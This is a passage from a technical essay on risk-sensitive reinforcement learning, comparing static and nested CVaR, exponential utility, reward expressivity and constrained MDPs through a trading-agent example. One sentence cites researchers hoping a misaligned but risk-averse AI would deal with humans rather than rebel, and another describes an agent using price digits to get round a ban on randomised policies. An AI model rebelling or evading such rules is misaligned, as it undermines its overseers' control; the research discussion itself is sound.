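If the agent always stands still, every total in the worst half is −10 million, so its static CVaR is −10 million. If it gambles after a loss, that half splits into totals of +2 million and −18 million, which average −8 million, so gambling has the better static CVaR. Measuring CVaR afresh after the loss reverses the ranking, because the gamble's own worst half is a further loss of 8 million, while standing still loses nothing more.

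After a win, an agent under static CVaR is indifferent to whether it takes the gamble, because ending with either 22 or 2 million leaves the average of the worst half of outcomes unchanged. It is also indifferent to a gamble of +4 or −8 million, which loses 2 million on average, and even to throwing away 8 million for certain.

The problem is more serious with the three strategies from the running example. Suppose the agent has just lost 10 million and must choose one of them for the second stage. After a win, it would buy bonds.

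| Choice after the loss | Possible totals (millions) | Static 50% CVaR | 50% CVaR measured afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | −9 | −9 | 1 |
| Diversified book | −2 or −14 | −8 | −4 |
| Crash insurance | −6 or −70 | −7.92 | 0.16 |

Under static CVaR, the agent sells crash insurance. Every total that can follow the loss is worse than any that can follow the win, so the worst half consists exactly of the totals that follow the loss, and its average is the ordinary mean after a loss. At a 5% tail level, the agent also maximizes the ordinary mean after a setback with a probability of 5% or less, as long as every total that can follow it stays among the worst 5%.

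The agent still needs favourable odds, and it ignores gains that would take it past the winners. After the loss, it would accept a gamble of +20 or −18 million but not one of +102 or −98 million, although the second has the higher mean.

After a good start, the agent ignores moderate losses but still avoids catastrophic ones. It refuses to sell insurance after a win, for example, because doing so could turn the total into −50 million, which would enter the worst half. This helps explain why researchers describe the effect of good luck differently. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) notes that an agent can take more risk once it has collected enough reward. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) found the reverse in a simulation of an agent walking past a lava pit. Under static CVaR, the agent took a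 fairly risky route at first but kept further from the pit once it had survived, when the only danger left was a catastrophe.

### When the plan and the later decision disagree

A decision-maker is time-consistent if it will later want to carry out the plan it made at the start. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call this principle rather vague because it depends on which criterion the decision-maker uses at each later stage. If that criterion is always the CVaR of future profit, static CVaR is time-inconsistent. Exponential utility would avoid the conflict because past profit doesn't affect how it ranks the remaining choices.

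Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014) give an example in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models* of an investor with two periods and two assets. The safe asset earns nothing, and the risky one doubles or halves in each period with equal chance. The objective gives equal weight to the mean and the 5% CVaR of final wealth. For an investor who starts with 1 unit of wealth, the best plan is to put half in the risky asset in the first period, then everything in it after a gain or nothing after a loss.

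The plan takes risk after a gain because a second-period loss would leave the investor with 0.75, the same as after a first-period loss, so the gamble can't make the worst outcome worse. But an investor who recalculates after the gain no longer considers the first-period loss that didn't happen, and moves everything into the safe asset.

The plan scores 1.03 under the original objective. Switching to the safe asset after a gain lowers the score to 0.94, below the 1.00 from holding the safe asset throughout. An investor who won't stick to the plan would therefore do better not to start it. Rudloff and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and measure the loss as the gap between the planned and actual scores.

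The gap can also leave a trader with too little capital. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (Marzban, Delage and Li, 2021) gives the example of a trader who has sold a call option and hedges it over two periods, minimising the average of the worst 40% of shortfalls. The static calculation gives a risk of 26.36. If the trader recalculates halfway through, the best holding is smaller than planned in two of the three possible situations, for example 0.36 shares instead of 0.50 after a price fall. Switching to the new holdings raises the risk, measured from the start, to 27.94, so the original estimate was about 6% too low.

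This problem arises when the agent replans during the episode, when its owner retrains it halfway through, or when a supervisor overrules a gamble that was part of the plan. The supervisor may well be right to object, but the rest of the plan no longer has the risk that the designer calculated. An agent with a fixed policy avoids the problem because it carries out whatever it learned.

### Why the agent needs its running total

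In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent can choose the best action from the current state alone. With static CVaR, the current state may not be enough. In the two-stage example, the best policy sells insurance after a loss and avoids it after a win, for a score of −7.92 million. An agent that can't see the first result must make the same choice in both cases. Always holding the book scores −8 million, and always selling insurance scores −9.24 million.

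The remedy is to add the running total to the state, or equivalently the amount the agent still needs to reach a target. In the original gamble of +12 or −8 million, suppose the target is a total of 4 million. After a loss, the agent needs another 12 million. If it doesn't gamble again, it stays 12 million short. If it does, it ends up either 0 or 20 million short, an average of 10 million, so it gambles. After a win, it has 8 million to spare, so it can gamble again and still meet the target if it loses.

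With discounting, the agent subtracts each reward from the amount still needed and divides the result by γ. A trading agent may already have most of this information if its state includes its cash and the value of its positions, but many agents trained on CVaR don't use it. Muni and colleagues point out that most policy gradient methods for CVaR consider only policies that depend on the current state, and the best policy may not be among them.

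The larger state also makes learning slower. Lim and Malik observe that an agent may have to experience the same event many times, once for each amount it might still need. A common shortcut is to estimate the distribution of future returns in each state and choose the action with the best CVaR from that point on. Lim and Malik prove that this shortcut can fail to find the best policy under either static or dynamic CVaR.

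In one of their counterexamples, with numbers added for illustration, the agent wins 1 immediately with probability 90%. Otherwise it can accept 0.01 for certain or try once more at the same odds. At a tail level of 5%, the second try has a CVaR of 0 when judged at that point, so the agent accepts 0.01. Judged from the start, that policy has a CVaR of 0.01, while trying again would have a CVaR of 0.8 because it leaves only a 1% chance of getting nothing.

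Lim and Malik's alternative keeps the estimated distributions but also tracks the amount still needed and uses it to choose each action. They support the method with proofs for cases where the best policy depends only on the current state, but do not settle whether learning always converges.

### A shortcut that researchers relied on

Profit has no natural upper or lower limit, so a designer who adds it to the state may need a very large grid of values. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed storing a tail level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their method used a formula from Pflug and Pichler that splits CVaR across the possible next states:

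CVaR of Z at level α = min over ζ of Σ ζₛ × (CVaR of Z in state s, at level αζₛ/pₛ)

Here pₛ is the probability of moving to state s, and ζₛ is the share of the tail assigned to it. The shares add up to 1, and αζₛ can't exceed pₛ. In the two-stage example, if the agent gambles after a loss, the worst assignment assigns the whole tail to the loss. The tail level after the loss is then 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 100%, so the agent should use the ordinary mean, which is −8 million.

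The formula is correct for a policy chosen in advance. Chow and colleagues also used it to search for the best policy. They let the agent pick the best action for every possible tail level, then looked for the worst assignment of those levels. For eight years, researchers relied on the claim that this method finds the optimal policy if the grid of tail levels is fine enough.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, refuted the claim with a small counterexample at a tail level of 50%. Half the time, the agent receives 10. The other half, it chooses between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 60% and loses 50 with probability 40%. Choosing 0 gives an overall CVaR of 0, and choosing the gamble gives −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method reports 4.

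The error comes from letting the agent choose after it sees the assignment. If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst assignment gives the whole tail to the state where it has a choice. If it gambles, the worst assignment gives that state 40% of the tail. In the calculation, the agent can avoid both worst cases by gambling when the state's share is 100% and taking the 0 when it is 40%. The worst remaining share is 60%, which gives 4. A real agent must choose one action in that state, and a finer grid doesn't remove the error.

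The counterexample contradicts optimality claims in several later papers and affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. Methods that store the running total are unaffected. Hau and colleagues also give a valid decomposition for VaR.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) explained that the error occurs when no tail level fits both the policy's action and the outcomes that follow from it. In their version of the example, the policy plays safe if the tail level is at most 50%. But once it plays safe, the worst half of outcomes lies entirely in the state where it has a choice, so the level there should be 100%, at which the policy would gamble. They also proved that the method's estimate is never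 below the true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. A designer can detect such an error by simulating the finished policy many times and measuring its CVaR directly.

They also show that the method cannot always deliver one of its selling points, a single policy that serves cautious and bold clients alike. In their example, clients with starting tail levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a current level of 50%, yet each needs a different action there. No algorithm can produce a single policy, based only on the state and the current tail level, that is best for all three. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each target level. Muni and colleagues' method avoids this limit because their agent tracks the amount it needs, and clients with different tail levels start with different targets.

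### Applying the measure at every step

The usual dynamic version is nested CVaR. The designer starts at the last step and works backwards, each time adding the current reward and taking CVaR again. For three steps without discounting, it is:

CVaR(r₀ + CVaR(r₁ + CVaR(r₂)))

In the two-stage example, the gamble counts as a loss of 8 million after either result, so the agent refuses it either way. Recalculating after the first stage gives the same answer. The best policy depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't need to track its running total, and the designer can adapt standard step-by-step learning methods.

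The drawback is that nesting compounds the caution applied at each step. Three nested calculations at a 5% tail level can produce a result determined by outcomes with a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Suppose an agent holds the diversified book for twenty independent quarters. The static 5% CVaR of the total is a loss of about 15 million, while the nested version gives a loss of 80 million, which would require losing in all twenty quarters and has a probability of about one in a million.

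Gagne and Dayan found that under nested CVaR, extra steps can make a plan look worse even when each step is favourable. In their example, each step gains 1 with probability 90% and loses 1 otherwise. At a tail level below 20%, nested CVaR can give a longer series a lower value, whereas static CVaR makes a longer series more attractive. They also showed that in a simple survival problem, nesting at a 10% tail level makes a 5% chance of death at each step count as 50%. At a 5% tail level, the 3% chance of a crash likewise counts as 60% in every quarter.

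A designer might try to offset this by raising the level at each step so that the levels still multiply to 5%, which over twenty quarters means about 86% per quarter. But an agent that maximises CVaR sells crash insurance at any tail level above 64%, so with independent quarters it would sell every time. The adjusted level is already above 64% with seven quarters.

Lim and Malik point out that nested CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose the first step has a 5% chance of leading to a bad state, where the agent is sure to lose 20 million. Otherwise the agent reaches a good state, where it gains 10 million with probability 99% and loses 100 million with probability 1%. At a 5% tail level, the good state has a CVaR of −12 million. That is better than −20 million, so the worst 5% at the first step contains only the bad state, and the nested CVaR is −20 million. The static CVaR is about −35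 million, because the worst 5% of totals include the 100 million loss.

The nested number is hard to explain to a principal because, unlike static CVaR, it need not be the average of any particular group of episodes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) lists this difficulty as a disadvantage of dynamic measures, along with their conservatism. Rudloff and colleagues defend the nested approach by interpreting each calculation as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount the investor would accept for the uncertain future. This explains a single step, but it doesn't show a principal how bad the whole year might be.

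### Which version fits the instruction

Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, describes a choice between static measures, which are easy to interpret but can be inconsistent, and dynamic measures, which are consistent but can be hard to interpret. For a principal, the choice depends largely on when losses do harm.

Someone saving for a payment on a fixed date cares about the total on that date, so a static measure fits. The saver must then let the agent follow its plan, even when that includes gambling after a bad start in ways that look reckless at the time.

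In the running example, however, a loss of 60 million in any quarter would end the principal's business. A static measure of the total treats a loss of 60 million followed by a gain of 70 million as a profit of 10 million, even though the business wouldn't have survived to earn the gain. Measuring risk every quarter is closer to what the principal meant.

An agent that optimizes nested CVaR alone would still buy bonds every quarter, whether the CVaR level is 5% or 50%. Rudloff and colleagues' nested objective mixes CVaR with the mean. If quarters are independent and the mean has a weight of 0.9, as in the earlier mixture, the agent chooses the diversified book every quarter, whether it is ahead or behind.

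This works only if each step is a quarter. If the agent trades daily and the designer applies the same measure every day, the caution compounds over about 63 trading days, although the principal's attitude to risk hasn't changed. The designer could instead apply the measure to each quarter's total and reset the total when the quarter ends. But the measure would again be static within each quarter, so an agent that was behind in the final weeks could have a reason to gamble.

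## Utility functions and what a reward signal can express

Economists usually describe risk aversion with a utility function u rather than a risk measure. The function converts each possible total profit Z into a measure of benefit, and the agent maximises expected utility, E[u(Z)]. If u is concave, meaning that each extra million adds less than the one before, the agent is risk-averse. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a choice between $900,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble has the higher mean, but most people would take the certain sum, because $2,000,000 is less than twice as good to them as $900,000.

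Several concave functions are in common use. Quadratic utility falls once profit passes a certain point, so it shares the main flaw of the variance penalty. Logarithmic utility depends on how rich the principal is. For a principal with 100 million in capital, selling crash insurance is worth as much as a certain profit of 1.06 million, slightly more than bonds. For one with 70 million, it is as bad as a certain loss of 0.31 million. Exponential utility gives the same answer at every level of wealth:

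u(Z) = −exp(−kZ)

The number k, which is positive, sets the strength of the aversion. Utilities are hard to interpret directly, so it helps to convert them into a certainty equivalent, the sure profit that the agent would value as highly as the gamble:

CE = −(1/k) ln E[exp(−kZ)]

This is the exponential measure proposed earlier as a limit on traders, with its sign reversed.

### The choice of k

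The table gives the certainty equivalents of the three strategies in millions.

| k (per million) | Bonds | Diversified book | Crash insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.35 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.46 | −1.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −25.5 |

At k = 0.01, the agent chooses the diversified book, as the principal wants, but ranks selling insurance above buying bonds. Its full ranking matches the principal's only when k is between about 0.014 and 0.057. The agent buys bonds when k is above that range and sells insurance when k is below about 0.0018.

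Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, offer two ways to interpret k. When k is small, the certainty equivalent is roughly E(Z) − (k/2) Var(Z), so k is about twice the weight on variance, λ. The approximation leaves out terms that penalise rare, large losses. At k = 0.03, the approximate certainty equivalent of insurance is a profit of 0.29 million, while the exact figure is a loss of 1.37 million. Exponential utility also always rises with profit, so the agent never refuses a gamble that might make money and cannot lose any.

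The other interpretation is a game against an adversary who changes the probabilities to lower the agent's mean profit but incurs a penalty for moving them away from their true values. A larger k makes the penalty smaller. At k = 0.03, the adversary raises the probability of a crash from 3% to about 17%. A designer can therefore ask whether that is a sensible safety margin for an estimate of 3%.

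Few principals could name a value for k, but they can say whether they would take a given bet. The designer can offer an even chance of winning X or losing half of X, and raise X until the principal refuses. At that point k is about 0.96/X. The diversified book is a bet of this kind, with X equal to 8 million. A principal who would accept a bet of +20 or −10 million but refuse one of +30 or −15 million has a k between 0.032 and 0.048, and a k in that range gives the right order in this example.

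The finished objective is still worth checking to see which policies it would accept. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for self-driving cars. The most risk-averse of these functions would accept a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the reviewers estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do.

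With a language model, the designer can describe the utility function in words. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution describing constant absolute risk aversion, the attitude that exponential utility expresses, and trained four models to follow it. The researchers hope that a misaligned but risk-averse agent would rather make deals with humans than rebel. The models never saw the test questions' format in training but were competitive with models trained directly on it. Two of the four generalised better than those baselines to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

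### Why past profit doesn't matter

If the agent has already earned w, its utility is −exp(−kw) × exp(−kZ), where Z is now the profit still to come. The first factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect their ranking. An agent that is behind therefore has no extra reason to gamble, and it doesn't need to track its running total. Its discount for risk also grows only in proportion to the number of independent quarters. At k = 0.03, twenty independent quarters of the diversified book have a certainty equivalent of about 29 million, twenty times the value for one quarter.

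A designer can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The value V of a state s is:

V(s) = max over actions of −(1/k) ln E[exp(−k(r + V(s′)))]

Here r is the next reward and s′ the next state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, without discounting or additions to the state, the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous objectives for which this kind of calculation always finds the best policy. Any such objective must keep its preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third gamble, a condition that CVaR fails. It must also keep that preference when the same sure amount is added to both gambles, which logarithmic utility doesn't always do. Estimating the whole distribution of returns doesn't make the calculation reliable for any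 other continuous objective.

Discounting breaks the pattern because it multiplies a profit t quarters from now by γᵗ, which has the same effect as multiplying k by γᵗ. If k starts at 0.03 and γ is 0.95, the effective k falls below 0.0018 after 55 quarters, and the agent switches from the diversified book to crash insurance.

### Can a step-by-step reward express risk aversion?

Utility applies to the total profit, but reinforcement learning agents usually receive a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Rewarding the agent with the utility of each quarter's profit makes it averse to bad quarters rather than to a bad total. For example, the utility can be rescaled to (1 − exp(−kx))/k, so that small profits keep roughly their own value. With k = 0.03, a profit of 8 million followed by a loss of 4 million gives a total reward of 2.86, while two profits of 2 million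 give 3.88, although both add up to 4 million.

Skalse and Abate asked whether some other Markovian reward could do better. They define a task as an ordering of all policies from worst to best, and a reward expresses the task if its expected return puts the policies in the same order. The reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

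Their theorem concerns two Markovian rewards with the same states, actions and discount factor, which must be at least 0.5. If the returns G₁ and G₂ rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, then:

G₁ = a + bG₂, with b > 0

Only linear rescalings are possible, and these don't change the agent's attitude to risk. The proof uses sequences that switch between two state-action pairs. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, such sequences can produce every total between the two extremes, which rules out nonlinear rescalings. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem needs this condition, but designers typically use discount factors of 0.9 or more.

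The theorem compares individual sequences, but it also limits how a reward can rank gambles, because a guaranteed outcome is a gamble with one possible result. A reward that ranked all gambles by a concave utility of profit would have to rank guaranteed outcomes too, with more profit always better. By the theorem, its return would then be a linear rescaling of profit, and the agent would be risk-neutral. This rules out exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utility. The paper's introductory formula for exponential utility appears to have a sign error, since it makes utility fall as profit rises, but the result holds for either sign.

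### Thresholds and penalties

Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold. This objective ranks every policy that meets the threshold above every policy that doesn't. It ranks those that meet it by the first reward and the rest by the second. Skalse and Abate prove that any combination of rewards that a single reward can express is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. The threshold objective isn't equivalent to any weighted sum, so a single reward can't express it except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

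In the running example, suppose the constraint forbids any chance of losing more than 10 million in a quarter, and the designer replaces it with a penalty of 40 million for each such loss. Insurance then scores 2.08 − 0.03 × 40 = 0.88 and ranks below bonds and the diversified book, as it should. But a policy that sells insurance 1% of the time and otherwise holds the book scores 1.99 and beats bonds, although it breaks the constraint and bonds don't. A larger penalty lowers the share of insurance at which a mixed policy can still beat bonds, but never to zero. The diversified book still scores highest, so the best policy is correct here even though the full ranking is wrong.

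A principal who would not accept any extra chance of ruin, however large the profit, needs a reward made of two numbers, with avoiding ruin ranked strictly above profit. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which preferences require such a two-part reward. They also show that the best policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike the best policies for constrained problems.

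### How much the theorem rules out

The result depends on a strict definition. If a reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The designer can give 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. This helps little in practice because the designer would already have to know what the agent should do.

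Even under a definition between these two, a reward cannot express some tasks. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates a 2021 result by Abel and colleagues that no Markovian reward can pick out certain sets of acceptable policies. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is "always go in the same direction". If a Markovian reward makes always going left and always going right both optimal, it also makes any mixture of the two optimal, including policies that change direction.

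Skalse and Abate also acknowledge an exception to their theorem. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the full history can be read from the state. A designer can then turn any function of the total into a reward. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would produce different behaviour in a different environment.

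### Adding total profit to the state

The objection is much weaker if the designer adds only the running total to the state, the same remedy that static CVaR needs. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that, without discounting, the agent can then receive this reward at each step:

u(new total) − u(old total)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant. With the rescaled exponential utility and k = 0.03, a profit of 8 million followed by a loss of 4 million gives rewards of 7.11 and −3.34. Two profits of 2 million give rewards of 1.94 and 1.83. Both sequences now add up to 3.77, the utility of 4 million.

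The reward is Markovian in the larger state, and the designer only needs to know how to add each profit to the total, not how the market behaves. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that every sequence of states matters. Most sequences of the larger states can't occur, because their totals wouldn't match their profits. For anyone training a trading agent, the theorem is therefore mainly a warning about what to include in the state.

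Other kinds of memory besides the total can also be useful. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, which keep just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markovian. For this principal, a machine could record whether losses in any quarter had already exceeded 10 million.

With discounting, the construction of Ávila Pires and colleagues works only if multiplying every total by the discount factor leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. Exponential utility fails this condition, although a designer can fix this by also adding the elapsed time to the state. The construction is also limited to expected utilities, which excludes CVaR and mean-variance.

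Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend the idea to both. An optimised certainty equivalent splits profit into a fixed amount b, which counts in full, and a remainder, which a utility function evaluates:

OCE = max over b of { b + E[u(Z − b)] }

If u(x) is x/α for losses and 0 for gains, this is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. If u(x) = x − λx², the best b is the mean and the result is the mean-variance objective. The rescaled exponential utility gives the exponential certainty equivalent.

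For a fixed b, the agent maximises an expected utility. It starts with b as its budget, subtracts each reward from it, and at the end receives the utility of the difference between its total reward and b. Wang and colleagues prove that for some starting budget, a risk-neutral agent that sees its remaining budget finds the best policy for the original objective, but the designer still has to search for that budget.

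They tested the method on a two-step game. As in the earlier two-stage example, the policy with the best CVaR gambles only after a bad first result. At a tail level of 25%, that policy has a CVaR of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the best policy without memory. One of their algorithms averaged exactly 0.75 over ten runs. For the mean minus the variance, the same algorithm scored 1.07, compared with 0.95 for the best policy without memory. With exponential utility, the extra state did not improve the result, as expected from Marthe and colleagues' theorem.

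When Wang and colleagues used neural networks, the agents tended to settle on a memoryless policy after about 2,000 training steps and found the best policy only after about 8,000. A designer who stopped training at the first plateau might wrongly conclude that the objective couldn't lead to a better policy.

These reductions also assume that the agent can learn how its environment behaves. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the agent has only a fixed batch of data and must also guard against errors in its estimates of the environment. With a general loss function, usually no equation splits this problem into steps, so the paper uses gradient descent to adjust the whole policy. Its basic method is guaranteed only to reach a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the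 best one.

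## Maximising profit under a loss budget

With a utility function, enough extra profit can often make up for extra risk. Some principals would rather set a limit, such as "earn as much as you can, but lose more than 10 million in at most one quarter out of a hundred". A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) expresses such instructions by having the agent maximise expected profit while keeping the expected total cost at or below a threshold. The cost can count events, such as large losses, or measure an amount, such as money borrowed. A designer can add more cost functions, each with its own threshold. Discounting applies to costs as well as profits, so a later crash uses less of the budget.

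In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, or learning without doing serious harm along the way. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) notes that people don't usually want the policy with the least risk, so the profit objective is still necessary. In the running example, neither bonds nor the diversified book ever loses more than 10 million, so an agent that only minimised losses above that amount would have no reason to prefer the book.

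### Selling insurance one third of the time

Suppose the cost is again 1 when a quarter's loss exceeds 10 million and 0 otherwise, but the threshold is now 0.01 per quarter instead of zero. Selling crash insurance has an expected cost of 0.03, so the agent can't do it every quarter. But it can sell insurance with probability p and hold the diversified book otherwise. The expected cost is 0.03p, which stays within the threshold as long as p is at most one third. The expected profit is 2 + 0.08p million, which rises with p, so the best policy sells insurance one third of the time, for an expected profit of 2.027 million.

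In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always among the best. To see why a constraint changes this, it helps to describe a policy by its visit frequencies, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t)

The expected return is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. The frequencies must also be consistent with how the environment moves, so the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere:

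Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and the last sum covers every previous state s′ and action a′. The objective and all the conditions are linear in x, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly when there are few states. The policy's probability of choosing action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total frequency of state s.

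If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. Without a constraint, the corners are deterministic policies. In the running example, the possible frequencies form a triangle whose corners are "always bonds", "always the book" and "always insurance". The budget cuts off the insurance corner and creates two new ones. One mixes insurance with bonds and earns 1.36 million, and the other mixes insurance with the book and earns 2.027 million.

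An optimal policy needs little randomisation. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single loss budget, an agent with thousands of states needs to randomise in at most one of them.

The best policy under a constraint can also depend on where the agent starts, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting point. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) demonstrates this dependence with a two-state example. A constraint on expected cost applies to the average over all situations, so the agent can take more risk in dangerous situations if others are safe. For example, if buyers wanted crash insurance in only one quarter out of three, the agent could sell it every time and still meet the threshold.

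Solving the linear programme requires knowing the market's probabilities. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies agents that must learn such probabilities by acting. It proves that if small violations are acceptable, the number of episodes needed grows at the same rate as in an unconstrained problem. If the final policy must not violate the constraint, the number also grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is the gap between the threshold and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Here the gap is 0.01, so 1/ζ² is 10,000. Learning to meet a strict budget for rare events can therefore take a lot of experience.

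### Risk management or a licensed gamble

For the principal in this example, the one-third policy earns about 27,000 more per quarter on average than always holding the book, but it adds a 1% chance of a loss that would end the business. Over twenty independent quarters, the chance of at least one such loss is about 18%.

This formulation ranks the three strategies as the principal would, with the book first, bonds second, and insurance ruled out by the constraint. But it fails once the agent can randomise. Under expected utility, a coin toss between two strategies is worth the average of the two, so it can't be better than both. Here the coin toss ranks first, because the agent gains nothing by leaving part of its loss budget unused.

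The 1% figure also applies only before the coin toss. If the toss selects insurance, the chance of a crash that quarter is 3%, and a supervisor who checks the agent's positions will see a breach.

The policy makes more sense for a principal with many independent bets. Suppose a firm has 300 trading units, each choosing among the same three strategies, with independent results. If 100 units sell insurance and 200 hold the book, the firm earns 608 million and has three crashes a quarter on average. The number of crashes will usually be between one and five, and the firm will almost never make an overall loss. A limit on the average therefore works much like a limit on the actual outcome.

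But this firm could let all 300 units sell insurance, which would raise its mean profit to 624 million with only a small chance of an overall loss. The budget is useful to the firm only if each crash does harm that isn't counted in profit, such as driving away clients. The defence also assumes that the units crash independently. If a single market crash would hit all 100 insurance sellers, the firm has a 3% chance of losing about 6 billion on them, yet it still meets its budget because the expected number of unit crashes is still three.

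A more common way to combine two investments is to divide the money between them. If the principal put one third of the capital into insurance and two thirds into the book, the mean profit would again be 2.027 million, and the largest possible loss would be 22.7 million instead of 60 million. But a crash would still have a probability of 3% and would always cost more than 10 million. The cost function counts all losses above 10 million equally, so dividing the money would exceed the budget, while the coin toss stays within it.

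### Doing without the coin toss

Even a principal who accepts the risk may object to the randomness. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes randomisation as "just too hard to sell" in many applications, because it raises questions about accountability and explainability. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

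The agent could instead follow a rota, such as selling insurance every third quarter, which makes its behaviour predictable but leaves the average risk the same. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for long-run averages and a single constraint, a round-robin policy is also optimal.

Another option is to allow only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. In the running example, this gives the principal the diversified book every quarter. In larger problems, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. McMahan's algorithm can get as close to the best profit as the designer wants in a reasonable time, but only if there is a single constraint and it is of certain types.

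A ban on randomising may not achieve much in a real market, because the agent can use market prices as a source of randomness. If its state includes share prices, a deterministic policy could sell insurance whenever the last digit of a particular price is 0, 1 or 2. That happens about 30% of the time, which keeps the expected cost at 0.009.

### What the limit can cover

A limit can apply to quantities other than the expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares seven common forms of constraint. The table applies four kinds of limit to a single quarter of the running example. A "large loss" is one above 10 million.

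| Limit | Instruction it matches | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of large losses at most 0.01 | "Large losses should be rare on average" | Insurance one third of the time, otherwise the book |
| Probability of any large loss at most 1% | "A large loss should be unlikely" | The same |
| 5% CVaR of the loss at most 5 million | "The worst quarters shouldn't be too bad" | Insurance 3% of the time, otherwise the book |
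| No large loss in any episode | "Never lose more than this" | The book |

Over one quarter, the expected number of large losses equals the probability of having one. Over twenty quarters, the one-third policy has an expected 0.2 large losses and about an 18% probability of at least one. The expected number is never lower than the probability, so Wachi and colleagues describe a limit on the expected number as a conservative approximation of a limit on the probability, which is much harder to optimise directly. The two limits differ most after the first large loss, when a limit on the probability gives the agent no reason to avoid another. The probability limit suits a loss that would end the business. If each loss does new harm, a limit on the expected number is more suitable.

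A CVaR limit accounts for the size of losses. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard limit on expected cost gives no extra weight to rare but catastrophic violations. They tested agents in a version of the guarded maze from the earlier CVaR experiments. The short path had the lower average cost but a small chance of a cost far above the threshold. An agent with a limit on expected cost took the short path. An existing algorithm with a CVaR limit explored too cautiously to take either path. Their own algorithm found the long path.

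A CVaR limit can still allow an agent to gamble occasionally. When the agent had to pick a single strategy, it chose the diversified book under a limit of 5 million. If it can randomise, it sells insurance instead about 3% of the time, because the book's CVaR is a loss of only 4 million and the agent can add risk until the CVaR reaches the limit.

A limit on every episode rules this out, since the agent can't take any chance of a large loss. If the book had even a one-in-a-million chance of losing more than 10 million, the agent would have to buy bonds. Wachi and colleagues note that such limits usually give more safety and less reward. Such limits also require the designer to know every possible outcome.

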